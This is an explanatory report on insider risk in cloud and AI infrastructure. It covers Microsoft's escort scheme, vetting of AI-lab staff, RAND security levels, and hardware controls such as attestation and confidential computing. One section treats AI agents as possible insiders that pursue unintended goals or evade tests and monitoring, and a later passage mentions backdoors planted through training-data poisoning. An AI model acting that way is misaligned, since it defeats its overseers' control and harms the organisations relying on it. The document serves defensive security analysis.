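Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department cloud systems three days after ProPublica's first report. ProPublica soon found that the company had used the same arrangement for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and Microsoft indicated it would make similar changes there. AWS and Oracle said they did not use staff in China for federal customers. Google said it had no escort programme.

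In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether the China-based engineers had compromised national security. He also ordered an outside audit, which was to include the code that Chinese nationals had submitted, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. Hegseth had written in July that foreign engineers from any country should never have access, but his department told ProPublica that it might let escorted foreigners support infrastructure, depending on their country of origin, if they could view systems but not operate them.

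The department's new requirements, issued in September, kept escorts but said they "must be technically qualified in the code/system or technology" concerned. The foreign workers must come from "non-adversarial countries". The logs must identify the escort and the foreign worker, and record the worker's country, the commands run and the settings changed, as ProPublica reported.

Congress then put a ban into law in the annual defence policy act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists section 1692 among the act's restrictions on dealings with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The section bars certain people connected with those countries from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The ban applies even when an American supervises them, according to GovWin IQ's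 *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025).

Descriptions of the ban differ on whom it covers. GovWin IQ refers to citizens of the four countries and other designated adversaries, while ProPublica refers to people based in those countries. The difference would matter to a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Beijing. An earlier House draft, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), based the ban on citizenship. It also defined indirect access to include learning about a system's configuration, network architecture or access logs, so an engineer who only watched the screen would have counted as having indirect access.

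The act required the defense secretary to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years. The Pentagon told ProPublica in 2026 that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything, so the public still does not know whether the escort system led to any harm.

The weak review of Microsoft's paperwork extended beyond escorts. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that federal reviewers complained in 2024 about a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for another large Microsoft cloud service. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive information moving between servers, but the government approved the service anyway.

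### What a second person adds

The escorts had clearances, but a clearance does not show that its holder can judge another person's technical work. Investigators look into an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and honesty, not whether the applicant can read a script. Federal maintenance guidance had already recommended that anyone escorting uncleared or foreign maintenance staff be cleared, authorised and "technically qualified". That guidance was written for on-site work, such as repairs in a restricted office, where an escort can do a lot just by keeping visitors away from screens they shouldn't see, whereas an escort who enters commands for someone else has to understand them.

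Suppose each administrator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier example of 10 future offenders among 10,000 employees. That is the chance that a given job is done by a corrupt administrator if one person can change a system alone. If a harmful change needs two corrupt administrators, and their chances of being corrupt are independent, the chance falls to one in a million. Vetting cut the share of offenders to about 1 in 2,400 in the earlier example, which would make the chance for a pair about 1 in 5.8 million.

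These figures assume that an honest approver recognises every harmful change. In reality, a corrupt administrator can also succeed if the approver is honest but misses the problem. If *p* is the chance that either person is corrupt and *d* is the share of harmful changes that an honest approver catches, the chance of a harmful change getting through is *p* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)]. With *p* at 0.1%, this gives:

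| Harmful changes an honest approver catches | Chance that one gets through |
| --- | --- |
| All | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 |

An approver who doesn't understand the work adds no protection against harmful changes, however honest they are. Even one who catches 90% of them reduces the risk about tenfold, not a thousandfold. Guaranteeing this approver's honesty would lower the chance of a harmful change getting through only from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000, while raising the share they catch from 90% to 99% would lower it to 1 in 91,000. Once an approver has passed reasonable vetting, a provider will usually gain more by making sure they understand the work than by investigating them further.

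A digital escort facing a disguised script was probably near the bottom of the table. Escorts may have been better at catching cruder misconduct, such as an engineer openly asking to see a password file. Some engineers may also have behaved better because they knew someone was recording them. The Pentagon's new skill requirement addresses the main weakness but will be expensive to meet. Someone who can reliably judge an engineer's commands could do much of the engineer's job, and Microsoft had adopted escorts to avoid hiring such people in the United States.

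Two skilled people can also fail for the same reason. Both may report to a manager who orders the harmful change, or a government may be able to threaten both their families. If the second person has a 10% chance of being corrupt whenever the first one is, the chance that both are corrupt rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. A provider can reduce this risk by choosing approvers from different teams and having the system assign them, so that a corrupt administrator cannot pick a friend.

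Boredom is a more ordinary problem. Someone who approves a hundred requests a day and has never seen a bad one may stop reading them. The provider can test for this by inserting faulty but harmless requests and counting how many the approvers reject, which also gives a rough estimate of *d*.

### AI agents as administrators

Administrators increasingly share their work with AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), agents that Defense Department staff build on the department's GenAI.mil platform may work with data at Impact Level 5. That is the higher of the two levels at which Microsoft used escorts.

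An AI agent with administrator permissions can do the same kind of damage as a human insider, whether by mistake, because an outsider manipulates it, or because it pursues a goal that nobody intended. Martin and Mercer proposed in 2025 that organisations treat such agents as possible insiders. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, made a similar proposal to the US government in 2026. They note that most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI models.

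Governments cannot vet an AI agent as they vet people, because it has no debts, relatives or former employers to investigate. Developers can test its behaviour far more thoroughly than any employer could test an applicant, but the results may not hold after an update or in situations the tests did not cover. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in conditions close to their intended use, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded the tests and monitoring. They also want clear rules for withdrawing a model's access. Their evidence of deliberate misbehaviour comes mainly from experiments designed to provoke it, and they acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in normal use.

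Because vetting reveals less about an agent, a provider has to rely more on limiting what it can do and recording what it does. Most of the controls in the repair example are easy to apply to agents. An agent can receive access to one machine for ten minutes, choose from a fixed set of commands and write to a log that it cannot edit. Approval is harder because an agent may propose changes faster than a person can read them, which would leave the human approver in much the same position as a digital escort. A second agent could keep up, but if both run on the same model they are likely to miss the same problems, and the one-in-a-million calculation depends on the two being independent. A provider could use a different model for the checking and save human approval for the few actions that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as deleting backups or copying patient files out of the system.

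## Should AI companies vet the staff who can reach their models?

Like a cloud provider's administrators, an AI company's employees can misuse customers' data. They can also steal the company's models or the knowledge of how to build them. Vetting matters more for protecting the knowledge than the models, because technical controls do less to keep knowledge inside the company.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the weights of the most advanced models at terabytes in size, which makes them hard to smuggle out. RAND suggests that researchers who run their own code on the weights could each take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a one-terabyte model. A thief could compress the weights and might want only part of them, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would need to take out no more than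 a tenth of the full size. Taking out a tenth of a one-terabyte model would still take one person about eight years.

Research know-how is much smaller. The later RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Suppose a researcher discovers that training a model on its data in a certain order halves the cost. The discovery fits in a sentence, so no limit on outgoing data will contain it. The researcher can mention it over dinner or remember it after joining another company.

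Such discoveries are also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A company two years behind on algorithms would therefore need about eight times as much computing power for the same result. A thief can use stolen know-how to build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model, which newer ones will overtake.

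### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should stop. The SL5 standard for AI developers is named after the highest level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main personnel measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
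| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Regular training, simulated phishing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Background checks for everyone, screening every six months for sensitive roles, an insider-threat programme |
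| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | A reliability programme for people with direct access to the weights, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No unsupervised access, personal protection for key staff |

RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Screening begins at SL3, where RAND also limits how many people can reach the model weights. Up to 100 people could run code on them with limited output, up to 50 could work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. The company would therefore have at most 170 people to vet thoroughly. Some experts wanted to cut access much further, to the low tens,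 while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND models its SL4 vetting on the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers military staff who work with nuclear weapons. SL5 adds little further vetting, but nobody may work with the system alone. The company also protects key employees from threats and extortion, since an employee who passed every check may still give in when somebody threatens their family.

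The protection that the higher levels provide is less certain than the table suggests. Some experts told RAND that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Why vetting matters more for know-how

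Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five classes of attacker to define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). They list 44 ways to steal know-how, including bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and drawing secrets out of someone in conversation. The experts at their workshop consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the category that covers these methods.

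Bandwidth limits cannot stop employees from leaking secrets they remember, but a company can reduce how many people know a secret and choose those people carefully. Limiting who knows a secret, or compartmentalisation, is the central principle of RAND's framework. At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, the company gives each compartment a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement.

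The checks on staff also become stricter at each level. ISL3 includes background screening for new staff in sensitive roles, spot checks, and software that looks for unusual behaviour on the company's systems. ISL4 adds travel restrictions, reviews of publications, and searches when people leave secure areas. It also requires staff who know the most sensitive insights to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At ISL5, only people cleared under a single country's system may learn certain insights, unless the company has an equivalent way to verify people. Some staff may also have to live on site.

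Many of the leaks that worried the experts would happen by accident. An employee may reveal too much in a conference talk, and a loyal one may be the most eager to explain their work. Training helps prevent these leaks, but vetting does not. Vetting also does little about researchers who take their knowledge of the company's methods to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that planted employees are hard to detect, and call the clearance requirement an imperfect defence against them.

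The framework does not recommend a level for every company. A company could protect its weights at SL4 and its know-how at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights. The experts broadly agreed that the strictest measures would damage productivity and collaboration, but disagreed about whether the added security was worth it.

### Where companies stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would protect them against criminals and insiders but not against states. The essay does not describe an audit behind this estimate. Even if the overall rating is right, companies may not be following RAND's recommendation for SL3 to screen their most sensitive staff every six months.

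The companies' own documents are more specific about some technical controls. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it lets only approved programs run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this in the network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises additional security during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability threshold, even if it never releases them. According to the essay, the framework is vague about what that security would be.

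In 2025 Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's weights report, criticised such commitments as too weak, noting in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. A company that promises SL2 commits to no measures against insiders, though it may do more than it promises. Nevo argues that companies invest too little in security because they bear only part of the harm that a stolen or sabotaged model would cause, and because spending heavily on it may leave them behind rivals that don't.

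### Known cases

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material on AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to build a startup in China (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

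On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions but upheld those for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release, almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which consists of five Chinese entities by Hess's count (*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google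 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Better screening at the job interview would probably not have stopped Ding. In their 2024 indictment, prosecutors dated the first copying to May 2022, about three years after Google hired him. They alleged that he pasted text from company files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A judge called the theft feeble, yet it went on for about a year. Repeated vetting might have uncovered his business interests in China, but controls on copying and uploading, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL3, address the method more directly.

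In the other prominent case, an unauthorised group reportedly used a third-party contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026. This happened on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group is reported to have used the model, but not to have copied its weights. Vetting only Anthropic's own employees would have missed anyone careless or dishonest at the contractor. At SL3, RAND wants every supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to have security as good as the AI company's own.

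The essay also describes two mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Checks on employees' debts or foreign contacts would not have prevented either mistake.

Colleagues may notice less before a theft than before an act of sabotage. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the 2005 study of computer saboteurs, the figure was about 80%. The studies counted different things, but someone who quietly copies files has less reason to quarrel with a manager than someone who wants revenge.

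### What the US government offers

In June 2026 President Trump ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as something the partnerships may include, along with sharing threat intelligence and staging practice attacks. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center has a leading role. It belongs to a part of the agency that already works with defence contractors, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

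The government could check a name against intelligence files that private screening firms cannot search. But the memorandum does not require anyone to be vetted, and it leaves open who would investigate, what standard they would apply, and whether the company would learn the reasons for a bad result.

The defence policy act that Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, and lists insider threats among the risks they must cover. The requirements would apply only to AI companies with defence contracts.

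Nevo's proposal goes further than either. He wants a national programme lasting two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, so that companies or the government could adopt them quickly if models became important enough. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and DCSA, which investigates most applicants for American security clearances, would design screening for AI staff with sensitive access. The government would speed up clearances for key employees and test companies' defences every quarter, including by simulating attacks that use a rogue employee's credentials. It would eventually own highly secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and admit only vetted people.

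Such screening might require exceptions to employment law. Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent. Private operators of American nuclear plants must investigate anyone who will have unescorted access to sensitive areas. The investigation includes a psychological assessment, and most of the electricity company's other staff never go through it.

### The dispute over foreign staff

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by the news site The Information that Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of a June 2026 executive order because industry objected. Days after that order, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, even inside the United States, which led Anthropic to suspend them. The requirement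 did not cover every immigrant on Anthropic's staff, because "foreign person" in American export law generally excludes permanent residents.

Exclusion has some strong arguments in its favor. Difficulty checking records abroad and pressure on relatives are especially serious problems for Chinese staff, and a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to support intelligence work. A company also cannot take back a leaked insight, so a single mistake could give away years of research. States have long accepted these arguments when protecting their own secrets. Requiring government clearance would have nearly the same effect as exclusion, because applicants for an American clearance must normally be citizens.

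American AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated in another country. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so a ban on foreign nationals would remove fewer than 70%. It would still exclude many Chinese researchers. According to figures that Just Security quotes, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

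China actively recruits Chinese AI researchers and is the main alternative employer for many of them. A company that dismissed its Chinese researchers would put people who know its methods on the job market, and some would probably take jobs in China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as one way that know-how escapes. Excluding Chinese researchers might therefore cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent, at least if it applied to current staff as well as applicants.

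Clearance would also be slow compared with the pace of AI development. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 Cyber and its successor GPT-5.5 Cyber three weeks apart. Defence contractors' employees recently waited eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, and AI researchers who waited that long might find that their project had ended.

American law generally forbids employers to reject refugees or recent permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company that wanted to employ only citizens would therefore usually need the government to impose the rule. Such a rule might also lead managers to discriminate against American citizens with Chinese names or families, even though it would not exclude them.

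Finally, clearance would give the government power over the companies. An agency that decides who may work on a model can delay a company's research by delaying its approvals. NSPM-11 already directs agencies, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is to prevent suppliers from disabling military AI systems. No evidence has emerged that officials have used vetting to punish a company. But Anthropic had to negotiate for more than two weeks to get the June restrictions lifted, and a company whose researchers all depended on official approval would have less bargaining power in such talks.

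### Vetting by role

Just Security proposes a middle course in which the depth of vetting depends on what a person can access. Most employees would have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

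The proposal builds on existing export rules. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Chipmakers and aerospace companies have handled this for decades with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how the company screens them and records their access. For some transfers of military technology to companies abroad, the rules already allow an employer to consider an employee's "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel to them or continuing business ties, instead of relying on nationality alone.

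AI complicates such plans because a model can produce controlled information that nobody stored in a file. An engineer testing a model's knowledge of weapons might receive an answer that the law treats as an export. Companies in other industries log who opens which stored files, but Just Security recommends that AI companies instead log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

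California law is another obstacle, since most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must describe the inquiry to the candidate, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. If the government helped, an agency could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but a candidate could hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it, and the company could not tell a well-founded warning from a mistaken one.

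Nationality would still matter in some cases. Licence exceptions cover certain technology for citizens of partner countries, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, and the government's policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep some employees out of weapons-related tests, but argues that the restriction should apply to particular tasks rather than all work on advanced models.

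### What each position depends on

Excluding foreign staff makes sense only if nationality predicts theft much better than the contacts, finances and conduct that vetting examines. The Ding case fits that claim, but one case cannot establish it. The company must also be able to replace the people it loses, which the figures on foreign-born researchers make doubtful. Finally, it must exclude people before they learn anything valuable, and it is too late to do that with anyone who already works on its most advanced models.

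Government clearance makes most sense when a company expects a capable state to make targeting it a top priority and only a small group needs to know the secret. Officials would have to decide within weeks, publish their criteria and let an independent body hear appeals, so that an unrelated dispute between the government and the company could not delay clearance for its staff. American clearances currently take far longer than that. Clearance is therefore easier to justify for a few people in a highly secure data centre than for a whole research department.

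Vetting by role works only if sensitive roles are few and technical barriers keep everyone else out. Companies can meet this condition for model weights, since RAND's limits would leave at most 170 people to investigate. Thorough, repeated vetting of this group is worthwhile even if it catches few thieves, because each of them could do enormous damage. Know-how is harder to protect this way. If 1,500 of a company's 2,000 researchers know its most important techniques, vetting by role means investigating all 1,500, unless the company first divides up its research and accepts less collaboration.

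Vetting also works only if investigators can find information about people who grew up abroad. If no American can see the records of a candidate's first 25 years, a deeper check may find nothing, good or bad. The company must then decide how much weight to give the years it can examine. If it rejects everyone whose early life it cannot verify, it will exclude much the same people as a nationality rule would.

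## How do anti-tamper controls work?

Anti-tamper controls make a company's machines harder to alter, even for people whose past the company cannot find out much about. They work the same way against a dishonest technician, a supplier's employee and a burglar. The controls have four aims: to resist tampering, reveal it afterwards, detect it while it is happening, and respond to it.

Suppose a technician wants to open the server that processes the health agency's patient records and attach a device to it. A locked cage around the rack slows the technician down. If they get through it, a numbered seal across the server's lid will show that someone has been inside, because the technician cannot lift the lid without breaking the seal and cannot easily find another with the same number. The seal is useless unless someone records the number and later checks it. An intrusion sensor under the lid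 detects the opening at once, which helps if a guard can arrive before the technician finishes. Some modules that hold encryption keys automatically erase them when someone opens the casing. A clumsy but honest repair can also erase the keys, so the owner needs a backup and has to protect that too.

### Four levels for the modules that hold keys

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, cards and programs that store keys and use them to encrypt data. Federal agencies must use it for modules that they or their contractors operate, according to NIST, the American standards institute that publishes it. The standard has four levels, which are unrelated to RAND's five levels for AI companies. The table draws on the chipmaker AMD's guide *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019).

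| Level | Physical protection | Operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Separate roles |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering, a casing that hides the workings | Log in by role or as individuals |
| 3 | A hard casing, numbered seals, erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door | Log in as individuals |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole casing, protection against induced faults | Log in with more than one factor |

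A Level 2 module may record only that an administrator logged in, but from Level 3 it must identify which one, which makes its logs much more useful after an incident. Levels 3 and 4 also require uniquely identified seals, according to atsec (2024), whereas a thief with a roll of identical seals could open and reseal a Level 2 module.

An attacker may also overheat a module or feed it the wrong voltage to try to make it malfunction and leak a key. At Level 3, the maker must either build in protection against such conditions or test the module rigorously under them, while at Level 4 the maker must build in the protection.

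A Level 3 module can sit inside a server with an ordinary lid, because the standard covers only the module. Anti-tamper technology for AI hardware as a whole is less mature. Nevo notes that the US government has withheld some of its anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive. He wants agencies to license or release what they can, and to maintain sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware.

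### From the factory to the shredder

A seal can show that nobody has opened a server since it was sealed, but the factory may already have fitted the wrong part. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond et al., 2022) describes a check that NIST developed with manufacturers including Dell, HP and Intel. The manufacturer lists a device's parts in a signed record and binds the record to that device's identity. The server carries the record in a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip on its board. When the server arrives, the provider's software verifies the signature and compares the list with the parts it finds. If the network card's serial number differs from the one in the record, somebody has swapped the card. The provider can repeat the comparison while the server is in use. The National Security Agency has released software that checks the record, according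 to the trade news site MeriTalk.

This comparison covers only parts that identify themselves to software, so it would probably miss an extra chip soldered to the board for eavesdropping. Apple inspects the physical hardware of the servers for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its cloud AI service. It takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and activates a tamper switch, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. When the servers reach the data centre, several Apple teams check them again using independent sources of data, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.

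Drives need similar care when they leave the data center, because a failed disk may still hold patient records that a laboratory could read. NIST's guidance on disposal describes three methods: clearing a drive, which prevents recovery with ordinary software; purging it, which should prevent recovery even in a laboratory; and destroying it. Overwriting works poorly on solid-state drives because they keep spare memory cells that ordinary commands cannot reach.

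A provider can avoid most of this problem by encrypting everything it writes to a drive from the first day, because erasing the key then makes the whole drive unreadable. Apple's servers automatically create a new random key for their data volume at every restart and do not keep the old one. If the data has to outlast a restart, the key must be kept, and someone may copy it before it is erased. Careful providers therefore also shred the drive and record its serial number.

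### From the first chip to the public log

An attacker can change code without physical access to the machine, so providers also need controls on what the machine runs. These controls form a chain of trust, in which each layer checks the next one before starting it.

The chain has to begin with a root of trust, which no earlier layer checks. A hardware root of trust consists of circuitry and fixed code inside a chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that NVIDIA, the leading AI chip company, fuses a key into each of its accelerators, which the accelerator uses to prove its identity. Customers can check what the key has signed but cannot inspect the key or the circuitry around it, so they have to trust that NVIDIA made the chip properly.

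To sign firmware, the manufacturer calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the whole firmware file and signs the hash with a private key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key and does not run firmware that fails. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, a controller made by another company, Microchip, also checks the first piece of firmware on some NVIDIA boards.

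Secure boot extends these checks to the rest of the start-up. The server's firmware checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader checks the core of the operating system, which then checks the drivers. If a signature is missing or its certificate has been withdrawn, the start-up stops. Secure boot will still accept old software with a known security hole if its signature remains valid. It also gives remote customers no evidence of what software started.

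#### Measuring the start-up

Measured boot provides this evidence. Instead of stopping the start-up, it keeps a running value that depends on everything the machine has loaded:

new value = hash(old value, next component)

A real hash is too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simpler one and treats each component as a three-digit number. The hash multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component, and keeps the last three digits. The firmware is 412, the bootloader 275 and the operating system 638. An attacker changes the bootloader slightly, to 276.

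| Component loaded | Value with the genuine bootloader | Value with the altered bootloader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware (412) | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader (275 or 276) | 159 | 160 |
| Operating system (638) | 751 | 758 |

The final value differs even though the operating system is the same. The altered bootloader cannot remove the evidence, because the firmware measured the bootloader before starting it and the chip lets software add to the running value but not replace it. Only a restart clears the value.

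An attacker could defeat this toy hash by also changing the operating system to 631, which would give 751 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change for a real hash such as SHA-256, whose values are 256 bits long.

Attestation reports the final value to the customer. Before the nightly run, the health agency sends the machine a fresh random number so that nobody can replay yesterday's report. The hardware signs the number and the final value. The agency checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the value with the one it expects. The agency sends the key that decrypts the patient records if the value is 751, but withholds it if the value is 758, leaving the provider with only encrypted files.

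A wrong value does not prove an attack, because a security patch installed by the provider the previous evening would also change it. The agency therefore needs the new expected value before each update, or its morning list will be late. NVIDIA's accelerators make the cause easier to find. Gu and colleagues explain that the accelerators' reports contain 64 separate records, and that the customer's software compares the hashes of these records with a signed list from NVIDIA. The software also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

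Attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. It therefore shows what the machine loaded, but not whether someone has since exploited a flaw in the running software. It also would not reveal that someone had poisoned the model during training, as happened to DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

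#### Updates and public logs

Updates are signed in the same way as the original firmware. They should also carry a version number, and the chip should reject any version older than the one installed. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall a genuine old version and use its known flaws.

A signature is trustworthy only if the process used to build and sign the software is secure. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into the company's software before it was signed, and up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised update, which had a genuine signature. Companies can make such attacks harder by keeping the signing key in a cryptographic module, requiring two people to approve each release, and having independent parties build the program from its source code to check that they get the same file.

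A public log guards against a supplier giving one customer a special version with a back door. The supplier publishes the hash of every release in a log that anyone can read and from which nobody can delete entries without detection. The customer's software won't send data to a machine running an unlisted version. The supplier could still release bad software, but doing so would leave permanent evidence that outsiders can find.

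### Protecting data while the model uses it

Even on a machine that passes all these checks, the patient records must be readable while the model processes them. Confidential computing addresses this problem.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV create confidential virtual machines on ordinary processors. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which the provider's management software never receives. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

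AI models usually also need an accelerator, and the protected area can include one if it is a recent NVIDIA data-centre chip from the Hopper generation (such as the H100) or its successor, Blackwell (such as the B200 and B300). The confidential virtual machine encrypts a record and places it in shared memory that the provider can see. The accelerator fetches the record and decrypts it internally, while a firewall in the chip blocks the provider's access. When a model runs on several Blackwell accelerators at once, the chips can also encrypt the links between them. Hopper chips do not encrypt these links in a mode called Protected PCIe, as a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms. The reply adds that equipment for reading the links may be hard to get.

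The main memory of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips probably holds data unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights, explains that the weights are in plaintext there because encrypting this memory would slow every access too much, so the chip controls who may read them instead. Gu and colleagues also write that data must be in plaintext there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that data stays encrypted in the accelerator's own memory, but its list of encrypted paths does not include this memory. Reading this memory directly would require a sophisticated physical attack, which NVIDIA's design does not claim to stop. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the chip, does encrypt the traffic to it, according to the company's release notes.

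#### What remains exposed

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined what an H100 would still reveal to a hostile provider. They found that the chip and its driver encrypt the content of commands, but not most of the information about the command queue. Someone who controls the server could follow the traffic and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time that large transfers take may also reveal their size.

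They then tried to read the chip's control registers, which hold its settings and status. The share of fields that returned a value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode. 1,042 fields still returned a value in confidential mode, and the researchers could not tell whether they matter because NVIDIA does not document most of them. They also could not assess the path that AI programs use for most of their work, because its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. For the health agency, the findings are less alarming than a leak of patient files, but they mean that outsiders have not been able to check the whole design.

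Confidential computing does not protect availability, since the provider can switch off the machine at any time. It also does not help if the agency's own program has a flaw, because an attacker who uses it to get into the confidential virtual machine can read whatever the program can.

#### How much it slows the model down

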